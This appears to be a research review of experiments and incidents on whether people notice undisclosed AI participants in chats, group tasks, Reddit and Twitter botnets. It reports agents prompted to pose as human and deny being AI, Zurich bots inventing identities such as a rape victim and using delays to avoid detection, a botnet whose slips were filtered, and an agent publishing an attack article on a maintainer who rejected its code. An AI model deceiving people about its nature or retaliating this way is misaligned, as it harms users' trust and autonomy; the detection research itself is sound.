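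Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They most often called the picture unrealistic, while the content of the conversation received the largest share of "very realistic" ratings. Yet with one of the two companies that supplied the faces, a text-only program could separate the agents' words from the participants' with an error rate of 8%. The best audio program had an error rate of 23%, and the best video program 33%. Because participants most often found fault with the picture, people who had only the transcript might have done much worse.

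The contrast between the two studies is weaker than it looks because no experiment here presented the same agent to some people as text and to others as video. The scam experiment recorded few doubts partly because nobody asked about AI until the end, while the video experiment recorded almost universal recognition partly because the researchers revealed the AI before asking participants about it. If Gressel and colleagues had also asked how long participants took to realise they were talking to an AI, they might well have named an early date.

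The result of Tavus's one-minute calls suggests that any advantage of video may also be temporary. Barrington and colleagues, who used Tavus faces for some of their agents, warn that their dataset reflects only one moment because agents are improving so fast.

### Asking the same question about human partners

*A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) includes the human comparison that the video calls lack. Participants were recruited through a university in the American Midwest. In each chat, one person questioned a single partner by text to find out whether the partner was local to the area, not whether it was an AI. The partner was a human in 85 chats and an AI (Llama 2, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus) in 60. Every partner was told to come across as a local, including the humans who weren't.

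The judges first decided whether the partner was local, then went back over the conversation to mark the evidence. The researchers asked them only afterwards whether the partner had been a human or an AI.

It is less clear how vigilant the judges were beforehand. Gao and colleagues write that they did not tell judges which kind of partner they had, but the judges may still have known that it could be an AI. Their task was to test whether the partner's claims were true, so they were in any case more suspicious than someone making a new friend.

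| Partner | Judged to be an AI | Judged to be human |
|---|---|---|
| AI (60 chats) | 46 (77%) | 14 (23%) |
| Human (85 chats) | 37 (44%) | 48 (56%) |

The judges took 44% of the humans for AIs (second row), so 37 of the 83 partners they called AIs were people. Without that row, the AIs would seem to have been fairly easy to recognise. The humans pretending to be local did not cause this high error rate, since judges called 41% of them AIs, compared with 45% of the real locals.

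The two rates give a d′ of 0.89 and a response bias (c) of −0.28, so judges leaned towards answering "AI". In "Human or Not?", where everyone was trying to spot bots, d′ was almost the same at 0.87, but players leaned towards answering "human", with a c of 0.18. The models and the length of the chats differed, so the similarity in d′ may be a coincidence. The difference in bias is what one would expect if a late question about AI makes people look back through the conversation for signs of one.

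A few judges may have become suspicious before that question. When explaining why a partner did or didn't seem local, one wrote that the answers were so vague that they probably came from an AI. Another had begun to wonder whether the partner was an AI because it knew so much, which was also the usual reason people became suspicious in the scam experiment.

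## Group work and discussion with unannounced AI participants

In a group, one suspicious person can alert the others, but people who are busy with a shared task have little reason to ask who their teammates are. The main evidence on such groups comes from the experiment by Yan and colleagues (2026). *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment, since the counts of answers about human teammates match exactly. The 2025 paper concentrates on how the AI agents changed the groups, and the 2026 paper on whether anybody recognised them.

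### Ten minutes with two teammates

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific in August and September 2025 and put them in groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Some groups ranked twelve items by their value for survival after a plane crash in a frozen forest. Others decided how a self-driving car should act when it must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The rest invented a film plot about the world's first artificial general intelligence.

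The 2026 analysis covers 786 people in 471 groups. Each group had three humans, two humans and one AI, or one human and two AIs, and everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. People consented to what the researchers presented as an online collaboration activity with other participants. The researchers did not tell them that some of those participants could be AIs, and explained the deception only at the end.

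Two of the three tasks were about AI, which could have made people more likely to suspect that a teammate was an AI. Any such effect was small. People called 29% of their human teammates AIs after the car task and 28% after the film task, compared with 26% after the survival task, which wasn't about AI.

Each agent followed one of two persona prompts. Supportive agents praised ideas and asked for opinions, while contrarian agents challenged suggestions and could be blunt. Both prompts instructed the agent to write casual messages of 1 to 20 words with some spelling mistakes, and to laugh off any question about whether it was an AI.

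The agents spoke on a timer, unlike the one in the Mafia games, which chose when to speak. About every 25 seconds, the software checked the chat and had a 50% chance of sending a message. That is about twelve messages in ten minutes, close to the ten to twelve the average group member sent.

Yan and colleagues describe these rules in detail but do not name the language model the agents used. The model can't have been newer than September 2025, so the results may understate how well current models would pass as human.

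### How often people called a teammate an AI

After the chat, participants rated how human, trustworthy, supportive and quarrelsome each teammate had seemed. They then judged each one to be a human or an AI, or said they were not sure, and briefly explained their answer.

| Teammate | Called an AI | Called human | Not sure | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
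| Human | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

The hit rate was 31.7% and the false alarm rate was 27.6%, which gives a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). Even at the upper end of that interval, a judge with no bias toward either answer would be correct only about 55% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the calculation treats all 1,572 judgments as independent even though each person made two and teammates read the same chat. Excluding the 16% of answers that were "not sure" raises the two rates to 38% and 33% but hardly changes d′.

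These totals combine different kinds of groups. The fairest comparison is within groups that had exactly one AI, because each person in them judged an AI and a human from the same conversation. The small difference disappears in those groups.

| Who was judged | Share called an AI |
|---|---|
| The AI in groups with one contrarian AI | 28.0% |
| The humans in those groups | 27.4% |
| The AI in groups with one supportive AI | 27.0% |
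| The humans in those groups | 29.3% |
| Humans in all-human groups | About 27% |
| AIs in groups with two AIs of the same kind | About 36% |
| AIs in groups with one AI of each kind | 27% |

The first four rows give a d′ of 0.017 for contrarian agents and −0.068 for supportive ones. The last three rows come from subtracting published totals from one another. The final row covers 85 people who appear only in the 2025 report, and adding them lowers the overall d′ to about 0.09.

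People in all-human groups called about 27% of their teammates AIs. People in the one-AI groups called the actual AIs that at almost the same rate, so those accusations are not evidence that they had detected the agents.

The 36% in groups with two similar AIs accounts for most of the positive d′ in the full sample. The only human in such a group might have noticed that both teammates sounded alike. But these groups contained no other human to judge, so the figure could reflect either better recognition or more suspicion. It may also be due to chance, since in the earlier report Yan and colleagues found no reliable differences in detection between types of group after correcting for multiple tests.

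Yan and colleagues describe the participants' bias towards "human" as slight because β was 1.065, where 1 is neutral. However, β equals e^(d′ × c), so it is always close to 1 when d′ is close to 0. Measured by c, the bias was 0.54, or 0.37 without the unsure answers. Both values are well above the 0.18 for players of "Human or Not?", who knew they were looking for bots.

The humanness ratings suggest that people were slightly sensitive to the difference between AI and human teammates. On a seven-point scale, AIs averaged 5.10 and humans 5.40, a statistically significant gap of almost a fifth of a standard deviation. The contrarian agents' rudeness does not explain the gap, because supportive agents also scored below humans, at 5.16. A faint impression can lower someone's rating but be too weak to change their answer from "human" to "AI". But the practical difference is tiny, and both kinds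 of teammate scored well above the middle of the scale.

It is harder to say whether a few people were good at telling AI teammates from human ones. Yan and colleagues calculated a d′ for every participant, found that the values clustered around zero, and concluded that the average did not hide a skilled minority. Two judgments per person are too few to support that conclusion. Someone who judged one AI and one human can score only −1.35, 0 or 1.35. More than half of the participants had teammates of only one kind, so their scores depend on an arithmetic correction for the missing kind. For the same reason, the weak correlation with knowledge of AI (r = 0.075) doesn't show that such knowledge is useless.

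### The clues in the chat and the clues people used

Yan and colleagues also checked whether the conversations contained evidence that people had missed. They measured ten features of each group member's messages: seven scores from a program that counts words of different types, one measure of vocabulary variety, and two measures of how long the member took to reply. They then fitted a logistic regression on some of the groups to estimate, from these features, the probability that a member was an AI. They tested it on other groups by picking the member with the highest probability in each.

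This procedure found the AI in 95.3% of the 149 groups with exactly one AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Without the reply times it found the AI in 96.6%, so the wording alone was enough. The AIs in these groups used fewer function words ("the", "of", "it"), a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and more casual, conversational language.

The statistical procedure had an easier task than the participants because it always chose among three members, exactly one of whom was an AI, while participants judged two teammates without knowing how many were AIs. This difference explains little of the gap in performance, since a score of 95.3% in a three-way choice corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3, compared with roughly zero for the participants.

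Participants explained their answers in twelve words on average, usually writing only that a teammate had seemed human or natural. When they judged a teammate to be an AI, rightly or wrongly, words such as "fast", "quick", "repeating" and "script" stood out in their explanations. A second regression, which predicted the participants' answers rather than whether the teammate was actually an AI, also linked suspicion to fast replies and stiff language. Participants were less likely to suspect teammates who replied slowly or wrote conversationally.

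Looking for quick replies or formal language would not have helped people identify the AIs, though they seem to have relied on both. In one-AI groups, reply times did not reliably set the AIs apart. Across all groups, slower replies were a sign of an AI once the other features were taken into account. Conversational language was also a sign, as expected, since the researchers' prompts required casual language at least 90% of the time.

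The evidence that people used even these two clues is weak. With ten features in the regression, p-values of 0.025 and 0.015 could easily occur by chance, and the features together explained very little of the variation in who was accused. Participants may have relied on what their teammates said, which none of the ten features captures, or different participants may have relied on different clues.

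### Did people ignore the evidence?

Yan and colleagues conclude that the conversations contained plenty of information about who was an AI and that people largely failed to use it. They are right that the information was there, but the regression does not show that participants could have used it, because the analysis relied on help that no participant had.

The researchers trained the classifier on many labelled examples, whereas a participant had one conversation with two teammates, got no feedback, and did not know until afterwards that there was anything to work out. A participant who noticed that Bob used few function words would have had no way of knowing that this pointed to an AI. People also don't normally count such words while arguing about whether an axe is more useful than a compass.

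The regression also learned to recognise these particular agents. The researchers tested it on new groups, so it could not rely on memorising conversations, but the agents in those groups followed the same two prompts. A detector can do much worse with an unfamiliar kind of machine, as GPTZero did with ELIZA. The 95.3% figure therefore measures how well someone could find agents of a known type after collecting labelled examples. A platform might be able to do that for a large network of similar accounts, but an ordinary user could not.

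Three explanations remain for the participants' poor results. They may not have been looking for an AI during the chat, they may have looked for the wrong things, or the useful patterns may have been too subtle for a human reader. Giving the transcripts to new readers could help tell these apart. If readers who knew that one member was an AI did well without training, the likely cause would be that participants weren't looking for one. If readers did well only after practice with feedback, the problem would be that participants didn't know what to look for. If readers did poorly even after practice, probably only a computer could use the patterns.

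In a further analysis, Yan and colleagues found that participants' judgments of whether a teammate was human correlated with how human and trustworthy the teammate had seemed, but not with the measured features. This adds less than it seems to, because participants rated each teammate's humanness just before saying whether the teammate was human, and those two answers would agree to some extent whatever people had based them on.

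### Influence without recognition

The agents changed some groups even though people could not identify them. In the earlier report, Yan and colleagues asked participants about psychological safety, or how safe they felt speaking up and taking risks in the group. Two raters who did not know which groups contained AIs also scored the quality of each discussion.

The headline result, that a contrarian agent lowered both safety and discussion quality, comes from the film task. Groups with one contrarian agent scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on safety and 0.86 lower on discussion quality than all-human groups. The published averages for the other tasks show much smaller drops, of 0.07 and 0.12 in the car task and 0.31 and 0.04 in the survival task. Criticism may hurt more when people are offering ideas of their own.

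Discussions with a supportive agent were rated higher in all three tasks, by 0.59 to 0.73 standard deviations. However, the raters scored the whole chat, including the agent's messages, so an agent that keeps asking "What do u think?" can raise the engagement score without changing how the humans behave.

These effects remained when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each person had identified their teammates. That adjustment is crude because it relies on only two judgments per person. Still, a rude teammate can put people off whether or not they know it is an AI.

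### A student discussion over four days

Chakraborty and colleagues studied a slower kind of conversation in November 2026. For extra credit, they asked 221 undergraduates on a marketing course at an American university to share Thanksgiving memories on a website that resembled Reddit. The website gave the students invented names and placed each of them in one of nine threads, which stayed open for four days. Students had to post at least one comment and stay for six minutes, and could come back later.

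Three threads had only human participants, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas that the researchers built from the writing styles of real Reddit users. After every two human comments, the software gave one of four agents a chance to reply, so AIs wrote about a third of the comments in the threads with agents. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for a separate set of simulated discussions but do not say which model wrote the comments in the student threads.

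The AIs in this experiment were only partly unannounced. During the consent process, the researchers told all the students, including those who ended up in human-only threads, that AI agents might take part. Nothing marked individual comments as AI-written. The students were therefore at the middle level of vigilance.

Afterwards, a questionnaire asked whether they believed that any participants in their discussion had been AIs.

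| Thread | Answers | Believed an AI had taken part |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 71 | 61% |
| With generic AI agents | 67 | 66% |
| With persona AI agents | 70 | 64% |

About 65% of students in the six threads with AI said that AI was present, but the human-only threads show that most of them would probably have said so without any agents. The 65% is therefore not the share of students who noticed the agents. Overall, 56% of students answered correctly. If all of them had said "yes", 66% would have been right, since that was the share who had been in a thread with AI.

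Counting a "yes" as a hit in the AI threads and as a false alarm in the others gives a d′ of about 0.12. This is almost the same as the figure from the three-person groups, but much less certain. The true difference, measured here as four percentage points, could be anywhere from about 10 points in the wrong direction to 18 in the right one. Accounting for students in the same thread reading the same comments would widen that range. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that students could detect the AI, but it can't rule out a modest ability to do so.

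### Why so many students suspected an AI

The notice during the consent process probably made students more suspicious by giving them a reason to expect an AI. Every thread also began with three prepared comments, which may have looked artificial.

The form of the question matters as well. Students answered about the thread as a whole, and a human-only thread had about 24 people in it. Suppose that a student suspects each of the 23 others independently with probability p. The probability of suspecting at least one of them is

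1 − (1 − p)^23

which reaches 61% when p is only 4%. Even a student who finds nearly everyone convincing is likely to have doubts about somebody. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people judged two named teammates, and even a 27% chance of suspecting each one would lead fewer than half of them to suspect anybody if the two judgments were independent. So 61% in one experiment and 27% in the other do not mean that the students were more than twice as suspicious.

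For the same reason, a student in an AI thread who answered "yes" may have suspected a human classmate, perhaps one with unusually careful punctuation. Chakraborty and colleagues did not ask which participants the students suspected, so nobody can calculate how often students suspected the right participant.

The students' answers hardly depended on how the agents wrote. Persona agents used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments and told stories of their own. Generic agents used those words in only 7% of their comments, although the topic was personal memories, and asked questions in 68%. The two kinds of agent produced almost the same share of "yes" answers, even though a participant who constantly asks about other people's families and never mentions their own might seem suspicious.

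### Live chats and slow threads

These two experiments suggest that reply times can be a better clue to an AI in a slow discussion than in a live chat, contrary to what might be expected. In the ten-minute chats, a random timer made the agents' reply times useless as evidence in the one-AI groups. In the student threads, students received replies within five minutes only if the thread had AI agents. Such a quick reply was a strong clue, but most students who got one simply carried on the conversation.

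The students could hardly have recognised reply speed as a clue, because each saw only one thread and did not know how quickly people normally replied there. The number of replies was similarly hard to judge. In human-only threads, 63% of the students who posted got no answer, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in those with persona agents. A researcher comparing all nine threads can easily see these differences, but a student who gets a friendly question about the family dog has nothing to compare it with. Members of a long-standing forum might notice a change sooner because they know its usual pace.

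The two settings also differ in how much each participant wrote. In the live groups, two teammates each wrote about a dozen messages, often in reply to the person who would later judge them. In the student threads, the average person wrote two comments of about 24 words. Students could reread everything, which members of a busy live chat have little time to do, but each person had written little.

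These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies differed in participants, topics, agents and questions as well as pace. Differences in what people knew beforehand make the results especially hard to compare. Yan and colleagues warned nobody, and Chakraborty and colleagues gave everybody the same notice, so neither experiment can show how much a warning helps. The Mafia players, who knew that one of them was an AI, found it far more often, but they faced a different agent and many had met it before.

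Both experiments also lacked a one-to-one condition. The same agents might have passed as human just as easily in a private ten-minute chat, in which case the group setting would not explain the poor detection.

Both experiments also measured suspicion only after asking participants about it directly. The saved conversations could show what people noticed without being asked, although a search for the word "AI" would turn up nearly every film-plot discussion. Searching for the agents' denials would work better, because the prompts gave them "lol, nope, just me here" as a model answer. Similar messages from an agent would probably mean that a teammate had asked outright.

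## Undisclosed AI accounts on live platforms

In most experiments so far, a researcher eventually asked people whether they had been talking to an AI. Users of a real forum don't get that question. They can ignore an odd account, argue with it or report it to the moderators, and their behaviour shows how people react when nobody has prompted them to look for an AI. This behaviour is hard to interpret, though, because usually nobody knows which accounts were AIs.

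### Four months on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule to test how persuasive language models are. They later supplied a list of the accounts they had used.

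*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. In one version, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The software posted each reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes, so reply speed gave users little evidence that an AI was writing.

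The moderators put the number of comments at about 1,700, while The Decoder gives 1,783. The archive that the moderators released contains 1,532, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of these. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers had tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, but it may have reacted to signs of spam rather than to AI writing. Its chief legal officer later said that Reddit had not known about the experiment.

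The remaining 13 accounts kept posting. The researchers themselves revealed them by writing to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as they had planned to do once the experiment was over. The moderators checked the accounts, filed an ethics complaint and told the forum on 26 April.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's first response to the complaint, in which the university said it had formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that after the public announcement, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The researchers also apologised. The university's ethics committee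 had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The committee later announced stricter reviews.

### What the silence can mean

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". People were reading the comments, since the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Two of the three versions of the system earned a delta for 17% and 18% of their comments, compared with 3% for human comments.

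The summary covers 1,061 posts. If nobody voiced suspicion under any of them, the true rate of open accusations was probably below about one in 350 posts. But the researchers do not explain how they looked for accusations, and 583 of the posts were no longer on the forum when they analysed the results.

At least one user did become suspicious. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, describes repeatedly meeting the same account in discussions and at first taking it for part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign. But its comments made no sense as propaganda, and MacGregor concluded that it was a bot but did not report it. MacGregor told this story after learning the truth, so hindsight may have sharpened the memory. Still, it shows that users can suspect a bot without leaving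 any record of their suspicion.

Other users may have had doubts and kept quiet. Some may not have cared who wrote a good argument, and others may have hesitated to accuse a person who claimed to have survived a rape, especially on a forum that enforces civility. Researchers therefore can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from users' silence.

The structure of the discussions also made the accounts harder to detect. The archive's 1,532 comments come from 1,515 threads, so at least 1,498 of those threads contained only one. A reader who stayed in one thread could rarely compare two AI comments, and the AI accounts almost never answered follow-up questions. MacGregor had more evidence because the same account appeared in several discussions.

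Jaidka and Ahmed found a distinctive style across the whole archive. About 75% of the AI comments cited outside sources and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier research on the forum had found that most human comments made no claim to authority. The comparison is rough, because a language model labelled the AI comments and the human ones came from other threads. A person reading a single comment could not see this pattern.

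Moderators would also have struggled to find the accounts by reading. According to Ho, the researchers said that the 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, on a forum that averages 7,000. That figure must be for all the accounts combined, since 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day. Players of "Human or Not?" recognised 60% of bots and mistook 27% of people for bots. A moderator who read everything and judged as well as they did would correctly flag about eight AI comments a day and wrongly flag nearly 1,900 human ones.

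The experiment shows that 13 AI accounts could argue on a busy forum for about four months without any known public exposure. Reddit could learn more by comparing how often users reported these accounts' comments with how often they reported human comments in the same threads, although this would measure reporting rather than noticing.

### The fox8 botnet

The Zurich researchers read each comment, so they could have removed any in which the model mentioned being an AI. The operator of the fox8 botnet, a network of fake accounts on Twitter (now X), let some posts of this kind through. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe finding the botnet by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Two Twitter users had inspired the search.

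The search returned 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, as 76 in a sample of 100 did. But Yang and Menczer noticed that many of the others linked to the same three suspicious news sites, and they found 1,140 accounts with such links. These accounts followed one another, posted stolen selfies and promoted cryptocurrency. No operator has confirmed what the accounts were, but the evidence is strong. Their recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model, and 81% of those were refusals to write something harmful.

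The botnet may have had more than the 1,140 accounts Yang and Menczer counted. Their search found 9,112 accounts, which is exactly the sum of those 1,140 and the 7,972 they mention that had used the phrase but did not belong to the botnet. So every account they counted had posted the phrase at least once. The count would miss any account from the same network that never made this slip, even if it linked to the same sites.

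A simple model shows how strongly the amount an account posts affects its chance of being discovered. If each post independently has probability s of containing a slip, the probability of at least one slip in n posts is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

The fox8 accounts had about 150 tweets each, and roughly 1% of their recent tweets were slips. The rate for the whole network was probably lower, because the sample includes only accounts with slips.

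| Share of posts with a slip | Accounts exposed after 20 posts | Accounts exposed after 150 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

If an operator with a slip rate of 1% adds a filter that removes 99 out of 100 slips, they move from the top row to the bottom one. Out of 1,000 accounts with 150 posts each, researchers would then find 15 instead of 780, even though the other posts would be as convincing as before. A fall in the number of discovered accounts may therefore mean only that operators have become more careful. Yang and Menczer expected this and called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg".

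Slips, such as posted refusals, also misrepresent what AI accounts do. A request for abuse is more likely to trigger a refusal than a request for a friendly reply, so a search for refusals will mostly find hostile accounts. A friendly agent that chats about football could go unnoticed for years.

Other ways of identifying the accounts did not help much. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily determine the nature of an individual account. Botometer, a Twitter bot detector, recognised almost none of the accounts. A classifier from OpenAI did better on a balanced test set, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. When the researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious.

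### Cases from 2026

Refusals like those that exposed fox8 are becoming a less useful clue as operators switch off the safeguards that cause them. In a September Mastodon post, JamesWNeal (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report in which US officials described influence campaigns run by AI agents. The agents used Chinese models and handled every stage, from creating the fake accounts to coordinating their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this.

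In another case, the person dealing with an AI account identified it straight away. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, describes a code change proposed by an account called MJ Rathbun. The maintainer treated the account as an AI agent and rejected the change as a matter of routine, because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published an angry article about the maintainer, and its operator later came forward.

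Here the maintainer was already vigilant after dealing with a flood of AI-written contributions and, in the preceding weeks, with agents that acted on their own. However, the case is known largely because of the article, and there would be no such story about an agent that contributed sound code and thanked everyone politely.

Users of dating services have often suspected that a match was an AI, but there is little proof. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit threads in which people wondered whether a match was a bot or asked what to do when they suspected one. Because they raised these doubts on Reddit, a study of only the original chats would miss them. One poster complained that a match had mistaken them for an AI and stopped replying. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) traces complaints about AI-generated profiles on a dating forum back to before ChatGPT, so people's suspicions don't necessarily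 track the spread of language models.

*Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes personalised replies and voice notes from accounts that promote adult content. These could come from an AI, but nobody has confirmed that they do, and some of the suspected accounts may belong to people.

### How common are AI accounts?

Available estimates mostly measure AI-written text rather than AI accounts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched 51 large Reddit communities for machine-written comments from 2022 to 2024. It found few overall, but they made up as much as 9% of comments in some communities in some months. Discussion forums, including r/changemyview, had the lowest shares.

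La Cava and colleagues chose a cautious method. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%, and they excluded every comment shorter than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. This left 9 million of 38 million comments. The messages that agents sent in the group experiments would all have been too short to include.

A more recent estimate for the web as a whole is much higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8 percentage points a year. The estimate includes pages that a person wrote and an AI edited, so it is weak evidence of how often people meet an AI in conversation.

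*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. But the study included only accounts with at least ten votes, and many of them were openly automated helpers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount covert bots, which may delete their accounts soon after users notice them. The number of undisclosed agents on Reddit could therefore have risen while the number of recognised bots fell.

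## What the number of participants and a warning each contribute

In the three-person chats that Yan and colleagues studied, people who had heard nothing about AI were barely more likely to call the agent an AI than to call a human teammate an AI. Mafia players knew that one of them was an AI, and most of them found it. This difference may not show how much a warning helps, and poor results from some groups may not show that an AI is harder to spot in a group than in a private chat.

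To measure either effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI and randomly vary whether people talk in a pair or a group, or whether they get a warning. No published experiment appears to have done this and then measured whether people noticed the AI, though a few come close.

### One witness or two

Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014, *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*) ran both kinds of Turing test at Bletchley Park in June 2012, with the same 30 judges and the same five chatbots on the same day. In 30 of the tests, a judge questioned one machine for five minutes. In another 60, a judge had five minutes to question a machine and a human in parallel. Judges also had control tests with two humans or two machines, so they could not assume that exactly one of the two was human.

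The machines passed as human in 5 of the 30 tests with one witness (17%) and 8 of the 60 with two (13%). Shah and colleagues add two one-witness tests in which the judge was unsure, which raises the 17% to 23%, and conclude that the two-witness test was almost twice as difficult for the machines. But even the difference between 23% and 13% could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.23). If the unsure answers aren't counted as passes, the second witness could have lowered the machines' success rate by as much as 19 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13.

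Comparison also has a drawback, because judges must divide their attention. In one transcript, a judge exchanged seven messages with a joking machine and three with the human, then decided both were human. Shah and colleagues suggest that a judge who finds one conversation interesting may neglect the other.

Rahimov and colleagues found a larger difference with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B.

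| Version of the test | Correct without persona prompt | Correct with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One chat window | 68% (28 of 41) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Two chat windows | 93% (27 of 29) | 71% (22 of 31) |

The difference can't be attributed to the second window alone, because time, pay and instructions also changed. The false alarm rate in the one-window version is also unknown, since it had no human partners. If its judges would have called 17% of real people AIs, the 44% and the 71% would reflect the same sensitivity, a d′ of 0.78. Without the persona prompt, the false alarm rate would have to be 5% for sensitivity to be equal in the two versions. Both rates are lower than those in two-party tests with human partners, which ranged from 27% to 44%, so the stricter version as a whole probably raised sensitivity.

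Moving from one window to two, along with the other changes, raised accuracy by 25 to 27 points. Adding the persona prompt had nearly as large an effect in the other direction, lowering accuracy by 22 to 24 points.

### Randomly assigned groups and notices

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to talk with one AI or several, but for other purposes. In *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), people discussed a distressing personal problem with either one AI agent or two. The researchers measured how well supported people felt, not whether they recognised the agents.

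An experiment on AI labels had the opposite problem, because nearly everyone recognised the AI without a label, which left little room for a label to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 98% of people who saw no label before a chat knew they had talked with a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. However, 29.5% of the people without a label later said they had seen one, so asking people at the end is not a reliable way to find out whether they noticed a warning.

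Zhu and Molnar's email experiment involved no conversation, but it comes closest to testing a warning because they randomly varied whether they told people that an AI could have written the message. Telling people this raised the estimated level of suspicion. The experiment included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether the warning would have made readers just as suspicious of those.

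### Truth-default theory

According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people normally believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. This habit usually serves them well. As *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) points out, people typically lie only when the truth stands in the way of their goals, so most of what anyone hears is honest.

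Yan and colleagues extend the theory from honesty to identity, proposing that people assume a fluent partner is human unless something makes them doubt it. If so, unwarned people should rarely raise the possibility of an AI, and those who do should usually be able to say what made them suspect it.

The debate games that Flamino and colleagues ran fit both predictions, since most students never identified an agent and something usually prompted those who did. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), an account of the same games, also reports that students did not prefer talking to humans over talking to agents.

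Truth-default theory only partly explains the results of the three-person chats. Yan and colleagues describe their participants as judging under truth-default conditions. That was true during the chat, but the final question, whether each teammate was a human or an AI, was itself a trigger for suspicion. People then called 28% of their human teammates AIs, so they were no longer assuming that everyone was human. The default can explain why they had gathered so little evidence by then, but not why they made such poor use of what they remembered.

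The assumption that a partner is human also depends on experience. It works well while nearly all partners are human, but should weaken as people meet more AIs or hear more about them. Levine's default assumption is about honesty in general and may be more stable.

In this theory, the number of participants matters because each extra person is another chance for something to trigger suspicion. If each of three people independently has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. The group benefits only if that person speaks up.

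The debate games allow a rough check of whether suspicion spread. Fourteen of 51 students identified an agent. If each student had the same chance of doing so regardless of the others, nobody would identify an agent in (1 − 14/51)³ = 38% of the three-student games, or about 6.5 of the 17. If suspicion spread easily, the detections would cluster in a few games and leave more with none. Eight games had none, which is too close to 6.5 to show that suspicion spread. Some students warned others, but the effect was too small to stand out in so few games.

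### What a warning could change

A warning can make people better at telling AIs from humans, or just make them more likely to answer "AI". The first row below uses the results from Yan and colleagues, and the other two show invented results for the same people after a warning. The "correct" column assumes equal numbers of AIs and humans.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
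| No warning | 31.7% | 27.6% | 52% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Warning changes only the bias | 54.7% | 50.0% | 52% | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Warning raises sensitivity | 54.7% | 27.6% | 64% | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Both warnings raise the hit rate by 23 points, so a researcher who used only AI partners could not tell the two warnings apart. But if 20 of 1,000 accounts were AIs, the warning in the second row would add about 5 correct accusations and 220 false ones, while the warning in the third row would add about 5 correct accusations and no false ones.

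A warning can raise sensitivity in more ways if it comes before the conversation than if it comes afterwards. People warned beforehand can ask odd questions, watch for repetition and compare one participant with another. People warned afterwards can search their memory or reread the chat, but they can't ask any more questions. An experiment on warnings should therefore vary when people are warned as well as whether they are.

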